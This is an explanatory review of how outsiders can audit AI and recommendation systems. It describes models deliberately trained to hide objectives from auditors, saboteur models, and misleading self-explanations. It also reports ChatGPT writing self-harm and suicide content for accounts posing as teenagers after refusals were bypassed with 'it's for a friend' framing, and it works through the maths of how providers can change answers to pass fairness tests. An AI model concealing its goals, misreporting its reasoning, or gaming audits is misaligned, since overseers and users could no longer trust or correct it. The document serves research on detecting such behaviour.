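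A plausible reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive. In a real dispute there may be no such instruction, and there would not usually be hundreds of replies already labelled as lies to train a probe on. The high scores in the table are therefore weak evidence that a claimant with access to a provider's model could show that the model had lied about a particular matter.

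The evidence here only partly supports Cen and colleagues' suggestion that one kind of access can often substitute for another. The suggestion holds for group gaps, where queries are enough, and nearly holds for familiar lies. It fails for altered answers when the tester sees only the final prediction, because no number of queries lets the tester do better than chance.

### A model trained to hide its objective

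In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) studied a harder target than the medical models, none of which had been trained to resist an audit. They trained a language model on invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models gave high marks to chocolate in recipes, among other things. Further training taught the model to exploit the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective.

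Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams in the game uncovered the model's objective. Goyal and colleagues contrast a team that had the model's weights and training data, which succeeded, with the team that had only an API (an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies), which failed. Only one team lacked inside access, which is a small sample. The successful team also had the training data, so the game does not show that access to the weights made the difference.

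Later repetitions suggest that the training data mattered a good deal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate activations into something a person can read. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic said the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. It had also used the same game to develop the agents, so these rates may be too high.

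In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They tried two black-box methods from the original study. One had the model write the user's next message instead of a reply, and the other had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. These had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original study, but both rates dropped to nearly zero in the replication after the model was trained in concealment. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared when it exploited the biases. They did not run a new game, so they could not say whether the pattern would have led anyone to the objective.

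The *AuditBench* experiment covered many more models, and its results favoured queries. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to reveal these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

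The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to complete. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some of the easier models, but on average they did worse than chat alone on the models with the stronger concealment training. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent often received a relevant clue from inside the model but still failed to guess correctly.

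One of the 14 behaviours resembles what a claimant might allege. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for looking inside the model helped. When the agent had the model generate users' messages in bulk, the invented users repeatedly claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people who said this. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This technique requires control over the raw format of the prompt, which an ordinary product may not allow.

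Behavioural tests do much better when a model does not try to hide its faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost in the averages. An outsider with thousands of outputs would therefore benefit from reading the worst ones as well as calculating a rate.

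### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Well before these experiments, researchers disagreed about how much access an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treated black-box access as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and works whatever is inside that system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that a serious audit requires much more than this minimum.

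- The possible inputs are too many to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.
- An auditor who sees only the final output cannot separate the model from the filters around it, or trace a failure to its cause.
- Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can show that a fault is absent. An auditor who understood the model's internal calculations could in principle provide evidence of absence.
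- Code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results show where a problem came from and what the developer did about it. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, since it concerns the making and use of the model rather than its inner workings.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the third point with flattery. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Even if the auditor tests many conversations and finds no example, the chatbot might still do this in others. If a classifier could not tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers this way.

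The later results support parts of this argument. The altered answers in Goyal and colleagues' second task clearly support it, because final outputs cannot reveal that fault. The hidden-objective game is weaker support, for the reasons given above, and *AuditBench* counts against the general claim that looking inside finds more. White-box access permits everything that black-box access does, so in principle it cannot make an auditor worse off, but in practice the agents with interpretability tools spent effort on false leads. The tools may improve, but as of 2026 a court could not assume that handing over the weights would settle what a model does.

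None of these experiments tested whether looking inside a system can show that a fault is absent. The lie probes failed on new kinds of lie, so a detector that finds nothing may have learned the wrong signs.

The fourth point has held up best. Searching the training data helped the agents find the hidden objective, and no one could have explained the low risks for the women farmers without records. Someone who can already show a fault through queries will probably learn more from the provider's data and documents than from the model's weights. Casper and colleagues also describe ways to give access without revealing trade secrets, such as an interface that runs an auditor's tests on the provider's machines, or on-site inspection under a duty of confidentiality.

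### What a model's account of itself is worth

An easier way to look for the cause of a decision is to ask the system. A court has already had to rule on a chatbot's account of itself. The answers are usually fluent and often sound right, which makes wrong ones hard to spot. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes checking faithfulness as an unsolved problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests give different results for different tasks and models.

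One such test, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), changes a single detail. A model answers a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, then answers it again with the word "secretly" added before "stayed late". If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the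 score is

gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, so they carried information about how the models decided.

Much of that information was available without asking the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and for the GPT-5 family it went from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference is evidence that models have a little special knowledge of their own decisions.

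Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car driving on and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone relying on the first explanation would have missed that the victims' sex determined the answer. Explanations don't seem to obscure bias in general, since in the income questions they were no more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in sex, race or age. But the average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes predictions.

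Explanations also change for reasons unrelated to the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary from one run to the next and may follow what the user appears to want. Asking for an explanation may even alter the decision. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), changing the wording around a task changed models' reports about their own state, even though the state itself stayed the same. A single explanation given in answer to a frustrated claimant's leading question is therefore about the weakest evidence of this kind.

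Training can change how a model describes its behavior without changing the behavior. Before it was trained to conceal its faults, the model in Sheshadri and colleagues' replication correctly attributed its unprompted film recommendations to biases in reward models. Afterwards it described similar habits as helpful suggestions but exploited the biases at about the same rate, so its denial was not evidence that the fault was absent. Models can also admit to faults they do not have, as the *AuditBench* models often did when Sheshadri and colleagues altered their activations to make them more honest.

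A tester can still use a model's explanation to decide what to test. If a screening system attributes a rejection to a gap in employment, the tester can submit paired applications with and without the gap. Different results would be evidence that the gap matters, even if the system's explanation was unfaithful.

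## Testing with invented user accounts

Submitting two applications that differ in one detail can show whether that detail matters, as long as the answer depends only on the application. Many systems also adjust their answers to the user. A video app chooses what to show based on a user's stated age, apparent location and viewing history, and a chatbot may have stricter settings for teenagers. If such a system mistreats 13-year-olds or people who have watched a hundred diet videos, a tester who sends queries without an account will miss it.

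In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) write this dependence as

next item ~ *A*(*S*, *H*)

Here *S* is the set of signals the platform can see or infer about the user, such as age, and *H* is the history of everything it has shown the user and how the user responded. *A* is the platform's unknown rule, which gives each possible item a probability of appearing next.

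A user's viewing history depends partly on the platform, since people can only respond to what it has already shown them. It also differs between groups. Teenagers and adults, for example, watch different things, so comparing their feeds mixes the platform's response to age with its response to behaviour. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers separate the two by running invented accounts whose traits and behaviour they control.

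### How a sock-puppet audit works

1. Create the accounts. Each needs a name, an email address and a date of birth. The tester chooses every detail that could signal a trait, or keeps it neutral. Morosini and colleagues used landscapes as profile pictures so that the pictures gave no hint of age or gender.
2. Fix the location and the device. Testers usually send each account's traffic through a proxy server, which gives it an internet address in the chosen place, and use the same browser or phone throughout.
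3. Give each account a history. During a seeding phase, the account searches for a topic and watches, likes and saves matching videos. It keeps up the same behaviour while the tester records its feed. Earlier audits often used fixed rules, such as liking any video with certain hashtags. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, had GPT-4.1 decide from each video's description and soundtrack. It identified the topic correctly 95% to 98% of the time.
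4. Run identical twins, meaning accounts with the same traits and behaviour. Their feeds will still differ, and that difference is the background variation.
5. Change one trait, such as the date of birth, on otherwise identical accounts, and run them at the same time as the unchanged ones.
6. Label what each account saw and compare. The trait matters only if accounts that differ in it diverge more than the twins do.

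Testers usually need more than one account in each condition. An early chance recommendation can shape everything an account sees later, so the videos it is shown tend to resemble one another.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know to be minors. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The Act defines an advertisement as content that someone pays the platform to promote, so a post that a brand pays an influencer directly to make does not count as one.

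In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's treatment of both kinds of promotion in December 2025. They created four pairs of accounts, each with a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21 of the same gender. Each pair shared one interest and had an internet address in Germany, and the date of birth was TikTok's only indication of the user's age. After a day of seeding, the accounts browsed for an hour a day for ten days. They watched, liked and saved any video on their topic and skipped the rest. A vision-language model then sorted the videos into paid ads, promotions by creators or brands, and ordinary content.

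The researchers dropped the pair of accounts interested in politics because the model labelled that pair's videos poorly. For the other three pairs, one human checker agreed with the model's label for the type of ad in 90.3% of 113 videos, and a second agreed in 88.5%. These six accounts saw 7,095 videos, and the model classed 1,346 of them as advertising of some kind.

Solarova and colleagues measured profiling by taking the share of an account's ads that were on its own topic and subtracting the share of ads on that topic shown to accounts in the same age group with other interests.

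| Account | Paid ads | Creator and brand promotions | Promotions on its own topic | Same topic, other accounts | Profiling effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | 148 | 91.9% | 5.6% | 86.3 |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | 240 | 64.2% | 3.7% | 60.5 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | 45 | 88.9% | 5.2% | 83.7 |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | 233 | 91.8% | 24.6% | 67.2 |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | 44 | 93.2% | 0.0% | 93.2 |
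| Gaming, adult | 208 | 93 | 88.2% | 0.8% | 87.3 |

The minors saw 28 paid ads and the adults saw 515, which fits the ban, although the minor interested in beauty saw more paid ads than her adult twin. Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok did not profile minors for paid ads, but this is much less certain because the minors saw so few. The promotions closely matched the minors' interests, and only 14 of the 237 were labelled as commercial.

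Solarova and colleagues emphasise that this profiling was five to eight times as strong as the profiling in adults' paid ads. That comparison is between different age groups and different kinds of ad. The adults' promotions were also closely matched to their interests, so most of the difference comes from the kind of ad. The accounts had also liked and saved every video on their topic, and a feed that learns from likes will show more videos on that topic, whether or not they are promotional. The result shows that minors receive commercial content chosen to fit their interests, but not that TikTok targets minors more than adults.

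The study had one account for each combination of age and interest and reports no duplicates. Its significance tests treat every ad as a separate observation. Effects of 80 points are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two beauty accounts, 86 points versus 60, could be a quirk of either account.

### One persona under changed conditions

Morosini and colleagues used far more accounts, running 1,120 on X, formerly Twitter, from November 5 to 28, 2024, just after the United States presidential election. They wrote 14 personas, combining demographic details from census data with political types from the Pew Research Center, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. For every post, they used the language model GPT-4o to choose, based on the persona, whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

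Twenty of each persona's accounts presented its own age, gender and location to X. Another 20 presented a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. The prompt describing the persona stayed the same, so the accounts followed the same rule of behaviour. The effect of a trait on an outcome *Y*, such as the share of toxic posts, is therefore

effect = (average *Y* with the trait changed) − (average *Y* with it unchanged), for the same persona

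Each account browsed both the algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which shows posts in time order from accounts the user follows. Before turning to the traits, Morosini and colleagues compared the feeds:

amplification = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

| Content | Share in Following | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
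|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

Amplification of 39.2% raises the share of toxic posts from 3.9% to about 5.4%. The For You feed also includes posts from people the user does not follow, so these figures measure the whole effect of switching feeds, not only the effect of ranking.

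Changing a trait had little effect on average. Of 18 estimates (three traits and six outcomes), two were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, where chance would produce about 13. Joint tests of the persona effects were significant for all six outcomes. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to these traits, but in opposite directions for different kinds of user, so the effects cancel out in the average.

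An average close to zero therefore does not rule out a disadvantage for one group. But the study does little to identify any such group, because about half of the 26 significant estimates could be due to chance, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. A null result can also mean that the platform never received the signal. X had to guess gender from a display name, so the absence of an average gender effect is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it looks.

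### Repeating earlier audits

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier tests of what influences TikTok's recommendations, chiefly one by Boeker and Urman (2022) and one by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). This took about nine person-months. The published code for the first test lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for the second did not work. TikTok had also changed its web pages, added livestreams and increased its advertising, so the team had to rewrite the software.

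They ran 17 scenarios in January and February 2025. In most of them, one account served as a control and the other differed in one respect, such as its country or how long it watched certain videos. Each account was meant to scroll through 250 videos in each of four sessions. The researchers compared feeds by their hashtags. For each pair of videos, they divided the number of shared hashtags by the total number of distinct hashtags across the two videos, then averaged the results over the pairs.

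Identical twin accounts in the United States had feeds that were only 10% similar on this measure, compared with the 35% Boeker and Urman had found. Background variation had therefore grown considerably, and an audit that used the older figure as its baseline could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a trait.

Some of the main findings also reversed. The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching more than 75% of a video had little additional effect. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video had the strongest effect, and that watching it repeatedly strengthened the effect.

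The reversal may not mean that TikTok changed its algorithm. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for genuine users who used only the website, while actions in the phone app were recorded normally. The bots' likes and follows may therefore have had no effect on their recommendations. Solarova and colleagues also used the website, so their seeding may have depended mainly on what the accounts watched.

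The choice of measure also affected the results. Under the strict hashtag measure, feeds in different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. Under a looser measure, which counted two videos as alike if they shared any hashtag, similarity was around 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the United States. An expert for either side could choose the measure that favored that side.

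When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some scenarios with new accounts soon afterwards, the results did not differ significantly. A sock-puppet audit can therefore be repeatable over weeks but out of date after some years. Several earlier studies had found that TikTok pushed users towards right-leaning political videos, but the accounts that Pecher and colleagues ran in September 2025 and January 2026 drifted towards videos opposing right-wing politics. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the change. The X study's data come from late 2024, 20 months before it was published, so its figures may not describe X now.

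### Accounts posing as teenagers on chatbots

The best documented test of this kind on a chatbot comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025). Its researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts, posing as 13-year-olds in the United States. "Bridget" was depressed, "Sophie" wanted to lose weight and "Brad" was interested in alcohol and drugs. From each account, the researchers sent 20 prepared prompts on that user's theme in a conversation of up to two hours.

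Within two minutes, ChatGPT told Bridget how to cut herself "safely", and within 65 it had written a suicide plan. It gave Sophie a dangerously restrictive diet within 20 minutes, and within 40 it had explained to Brad how to hide being drunk at school. When it refused, the researchers could easily get round the refusal by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation. They recorded their screens, according to CCDH's full report, *Fake friend* (2025). The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges, as reported in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

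The most quoted figure from this test is that 53% of 1,200 responses were harmful. CCDH got those responses by sending 60 prompts 20 times each through the API, not through the three accounts. The API bypasses the consumer product and whatever it does with a user's age. The 53% is therefore a failure rate for those prompts, which were about dangerous subjects, and does not measure how often ChatGPT harmed users registered as 13. The direct evidence of that is the three recorded conversations, which are too few to give a rate.

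The test also had no matching adult accounts, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT treated a supposed child differently from an adult. A complaint that a chatbot's protections for teenagers made no difference would need that comparison, but a complaint that it gave a child instructions for self-harm would not.

In a test published in March 2026, CCDH and CNN asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks, using accounts for invented 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that eight of the ten assisted, across more than 700 responses. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and that only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website, takes Claude's refusals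 as proof that such safeguards are technically possible. A claimant could cite this against a provider that says it could have done nothing more.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) isolates the effect of age more cleanly, but without accounts. It describes 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots through their APIs. In about half of them, an added instruction told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should put the teenager's safety first. Comparing the halves can show how this instruction changes a model's answers, but only an account in a company's app can test whether the app gives its model any such instruction when a 13-year-old signs up.

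### Whether invented users can stand in for real ones

A provider will probably object that no real person behaves like a sock puppet, because the accounts are new and have a single interest that never fades. Morosini and colleagues answer that their comparison works without lifelike users, as long as the accounts' behaviour follows the same rule in every condition and is realistic enough to trigger personalisation.

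Suppose GPT-4o likes political posts more readily than people do, and this adds *b* to the share of political posts in an account's feed. If the share would otherwise be *y*₁ with the trait changed and *y*₀ with it unchanged, then

(*y*₁ + *b*) − (*y*₀ + *b*) = *y*₁ − *y*₀

and the unrealistic behaviour cancels out. This works only if *b* is the same in both conditions. If X gave more weight to political likes from older users, for example, the extra likes would exaggerate the effect of age. Nor does the cancellation protect the amplification figures, because the accounts' likes help to determine what the For You feed contains, as Morosini and colleagues acknowledge.

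Tests with invented accounts are strongest when the allegation is that something can happen at all. A real child could type the same words as CCDH's researchers, so it makes little difference that Bridget was invented. The tests are weakest for questions about how many real users a fault affects. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learned which actions in TikTok's phone app would bring up a chosen kind of content. It got TikTok to show twice as much negative mental-health content as in a control run. This shows that liking and skipping can lead an account to such content. But the program was built to seek it out, and most teenagers presumably aren't looking for it, so the result doesn't show how many of them would see it.

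Invented accounts also test how a platform treats a declared age. Many children give a false date of birth, so an audit like Solarova and colleagues' provides little evidence about how TikTok treats a 13-year-old registered as 20. A platform may also treat new accounts differently from established ones, since it might give more weight to the profile when it has little history to go on.

Records from real users can fill some of these gaps. Researchers have asked TikTok users to donate their viewing histories, which show what people watched but do not let researchers change one trait of a user while holding the rest constant. Individual reports can also reveal faults worth testing. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a user reports that a companion chatbot continued to use sexual language after they told it they were underage. A tester could repeat that exchange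 using accounts with different declared ages to find out how general the problem is.

### Legal risks for testers in the United States

Opening an account under a false name nearly always breaks the platform's terms of service, and scraping its pages usually does too. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) reviews the legal consequences as of early 2025. Many testers worry most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, a crime and grounds for a civil suit. Courts have considerably reduced testers' risk under this law.

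In *Sandvig*, a case brought by academic researchers and a media outlet, a federal court in Washington held in 2018 that the plaintiffs had a First Amendment interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities" to websites. It dismissed the case in 2020 because it found that the CFAA did not cover their research. Platforms can still sue for breach of contract, so Morosini and colleagues overstate the decision when they write that it allowed researchers to violate terms of service. The Supreme Court then narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are entitled to access a computer do not violate the Act merely by using that access for a purpose its owner forbids.

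In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors to decline CFAA cases over good-faith security research. Xiao and colleagues doubt that this changed much in practice, and say it is still unclear how the CFAA applies to adversarial attacks on AI systems. A test for bias or bad advice may not count as security research.

Contract claims have become the more likely threat. X sued CCDH for collecting data from the platform. In 2024 a federal court in California used a state law that protects public advocacy from such suits to strike the claims, and found that X could not recover damages for the alleged breach. X's appeal was still pending in early 2025. Also in 2024, Meta lost a contract claim against the data company Bright Data because Bright Data had collected public pages without acting as a "user" of Facebook. People who run sock puppets can hardly use that defence, because opening an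 account normally means accepting the terms. They would have to argue that the breach caused little or no loss.

Xiao and colleagues consider fraud law the neglected danger. Federal wire fraud requires a material deception, an intent to defraud, an interstate communication and a scheme that would deprive the victim of money or property. A tester who takes no money may still be at risk, because the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property. However, a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover television reporters, reasoning that a scheme to expose bad practices is not fraudulent. Nobody knows how far courts would extend that reasoning to researchers. Their best-known example of a wire fraud charge against research activity is the prosecution of Aaron Swartz, but he concealed his identity while downloading material from the database JSTOR,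 which is quite different from auditing an algorithm. Xiao and colleagues advise testers to use no more deception than the study needs and to pay the normal price for any paid service.

Even a weak legal claim can stop a test. Universities may press researchers to drop a project, and a graduate student on a visa has much more to lose than a tenured professor. A platform can also close the accounts. Meta suspended the accounts of Laura Edelson and others at New York University who had gathered data on its political advertising, and researchers have little legal right to regain access.

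Abdo and colleagues (2022) proposed a safe harbour, a rule shielding good-faith research on platforms from liability. Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed one for testing AI systems, together with a way for researchers to keep their access. In early 2025 the CFAA still had no exemption for research. European researchers have a stronger legal position under the Digital Services Act. Solarova and colleagues and Mosnar and colleagues rely on Article 40(12), which they read as permitting researchers to breach terms of service when studying systemic risks. TikTok still banned five of the accounts in the 2025 study before the work was finished and 15 more afterwards.

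## When the provider can recognise or change the test

Testing a system's outputs shows how it treats ordinary users only if it answers testers the same way. A provider that can recognise test queries can give testers better answers. Researchers call this fairwashing when the aim is to make an unfair system look fair. A provider can also answer honestly during the test and change the system afterwards.

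### Meta and the Japanese regulators

A well-documented case involves a search tool, not an AI model. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a public Ad Library where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were worried about a large number of scam ads, some with celebrity endorsements faked by AI, and used the library to check how well Meta was removing them. Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents about the company's response and reported on them on December 31, 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reprinted the report that day, and Interaksyon reprinted it later as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

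According to the documents, Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. It stepped up enforcement overall, but its staff also identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. The aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that each new search triggered another enforcement check on the ads it returned.

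Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading because the company removed the ads from its platforms altogether. The deletions did protect users, but the number of scam ads under popular search terms reliably indicates the total only if Meta polices those ads the same way as the rest. Once its staff concentrated on them, the number could fall to zero while scam ads with other wording stayed up. To do this, Meta only had to predict what regulators would search for, without identifying any of them.

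The European Commission has since provisionally found that Meta's handling of scam ads breaks the Digital Services Act. The finding focuses on how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*.

### How few answers a provider has to change

The provider of an AI system can change the system's answers to pass a test. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers it must change to hide a gap in favourable answers between two groups, when the test allows a gap up to some tolerance.

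Changing one answer in a group of 200 moves that group's rate by 1/200 and leaves the other group's rate as it was. One change can therefore reduce the gap by at most 1/*n*ₘᵢₙ, where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the number of queries from the smaller group. If *d* is the gap that the honest answers would show and ε is the tolerance, the number of changed answers *m* must satisfy

*m* ≥ (*d* − ε) × *n*ₘᵢₙ

rounded up to a whole number. In Godinot and colleagues' example, a tester sends 400 queries, 200 for each group, and the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. The provider needs to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. If only 40 of the 400 queries came from the smaller group, one changed answer would be enough.

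The example makes cheating look slightly easier than it is. With 200 applications per group and pass rates near 50%, the gap has a standard error of 0.05, so a careful tester would draw no conclusion from a difference of 0.01. Changing two answers matters when a rule sets a fixed limit and the measured gap is just above it. To hide an excess of 0.10, the provider would have to change 20 answers.

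### Catching the changed answers

A tester can include some check queries to which the system's normal answer is already known, perhaps from submitting them earlier through the public product. If the answer during the test is different, the provider may have changed it. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching at least one changed answer as

*P* = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

- *n* is the number of queries in the test.
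- *m* is the number of answers the provider changes.
- *k* is the number of check queries.
- *q* is the probability that the provider cannot tell a check query from the others.

A single check query exposes the provider with probability *qm*/*n*. The term in brackets is the probability that it does not, and raising this to the power *k* gives the probability that none of the check queries exposes the provider. The table shows the result for 50 check queries in a test of 400.

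| Answers changed | Excess gap hidden | Detection if *q* = 1 | Detection if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 22% | 12% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 92% | 72% |

Large manipulations are therefore quite hard to hide from a tester with good check queries. But if the provider recognises every check query, *q* is 0 and the chance of detection is also 0, however many check queries the tester sends.

The formula also assumes that an honest system always repeats its answers. Language models often don't, so a single mismatch proves little. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) count mismatches and flag the provider only if there are more than an honest one would produce. They simulated a provider whose income-prediction model was biased against women. Ordinary users got this model, while testers got altered answers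 through a special interface. By checking 127 of 750 queries against the public interface, the tester detected the manipulation 70% of the time, even though the method guessed gender from first names and was right for only 94.2% of them.

A tester who used only the special interface could not have detected the manipulation, because altered answers that meet the fairness threshold look the same as answers from a fair system. Sending more queries to the same interface doesn't help. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, testers who saw only outputs likewise did no better than chance at spotting substituted answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also warn testers not to let the provider supply the normal rate of mismatches, because the provider could set it high enough to hide its own manipulation.

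Testers can also use what they know about the task. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the tester decides in advance what answers an honest system could plausibly give, then looks for answers that don't fit. This works only if the provider doesn't know exactly what the tester expects.

### Changing the system after the test

*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) formulated the problem of a provider that passes a test and then switches to another model. The tester can repeat the old queries, so the new model must answer those the same way, but it can answer any others differently. A set of queries is "manipulation-proof" if every model that fits the recorded answers has nearly the same gap between groups. Ideally, a few well-chosen queries would be enough.

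For sufficiently flexible models this is impossible, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved. If a model can give any combination of answers, its answers to the test queries place no limit on the rest. Suppose the tester has queried a share *a* of one group and *b* of the other. The difference between the largest and smallest gaps that still fit the recorded answers is then

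2 − (*a* + *b*)

Before any testing, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of 2. Querying 10% of each group reduces the range only to 1.8. The size of the range depends on how many members of each group the tester queries, not which ones, so no strategy can give a better guarantee than random sampling in the same proportions, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. The same is true of models that can fit any moderately large set of answers and still be accurate elsewhere, which the paper takes to include today's large models. It is also true if the tester doesn't know what type of model the provider uses, as most outsiders don't.

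Random sampling is still a good way to estimate the gap on the day of the test. The theorem is about how much the answers limit what the provider can do later.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room a limited number of queries leaves. Let *N* be the number of people whose answers the provider could change to widen the gap, meaning rejected members of the favoured group and accepted members of the other group. With a budget of *B* queries, and *s*ₘₐₓ people in the larger group, the provider can increase the gap after the test by at least

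(*N* − *B*)/*s*ₘₐₓ

or by zero if *B* is larger than *N*. Suppose each group has 500 people and the system accepts 50% of one and 40% of the other. Then *N* is 250 + 200 = 450. Even if the tester aims 100 queries entirely at those 450 people, the gap can grow by 350/500 = 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80.

A second bound applies when the test must also give a roughly correct estimate of the original gap. For two groups of equal size *s*, with half the queries going to each, the possible increase is

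(*N* − *B*(1 + *t*)/2)/*s*

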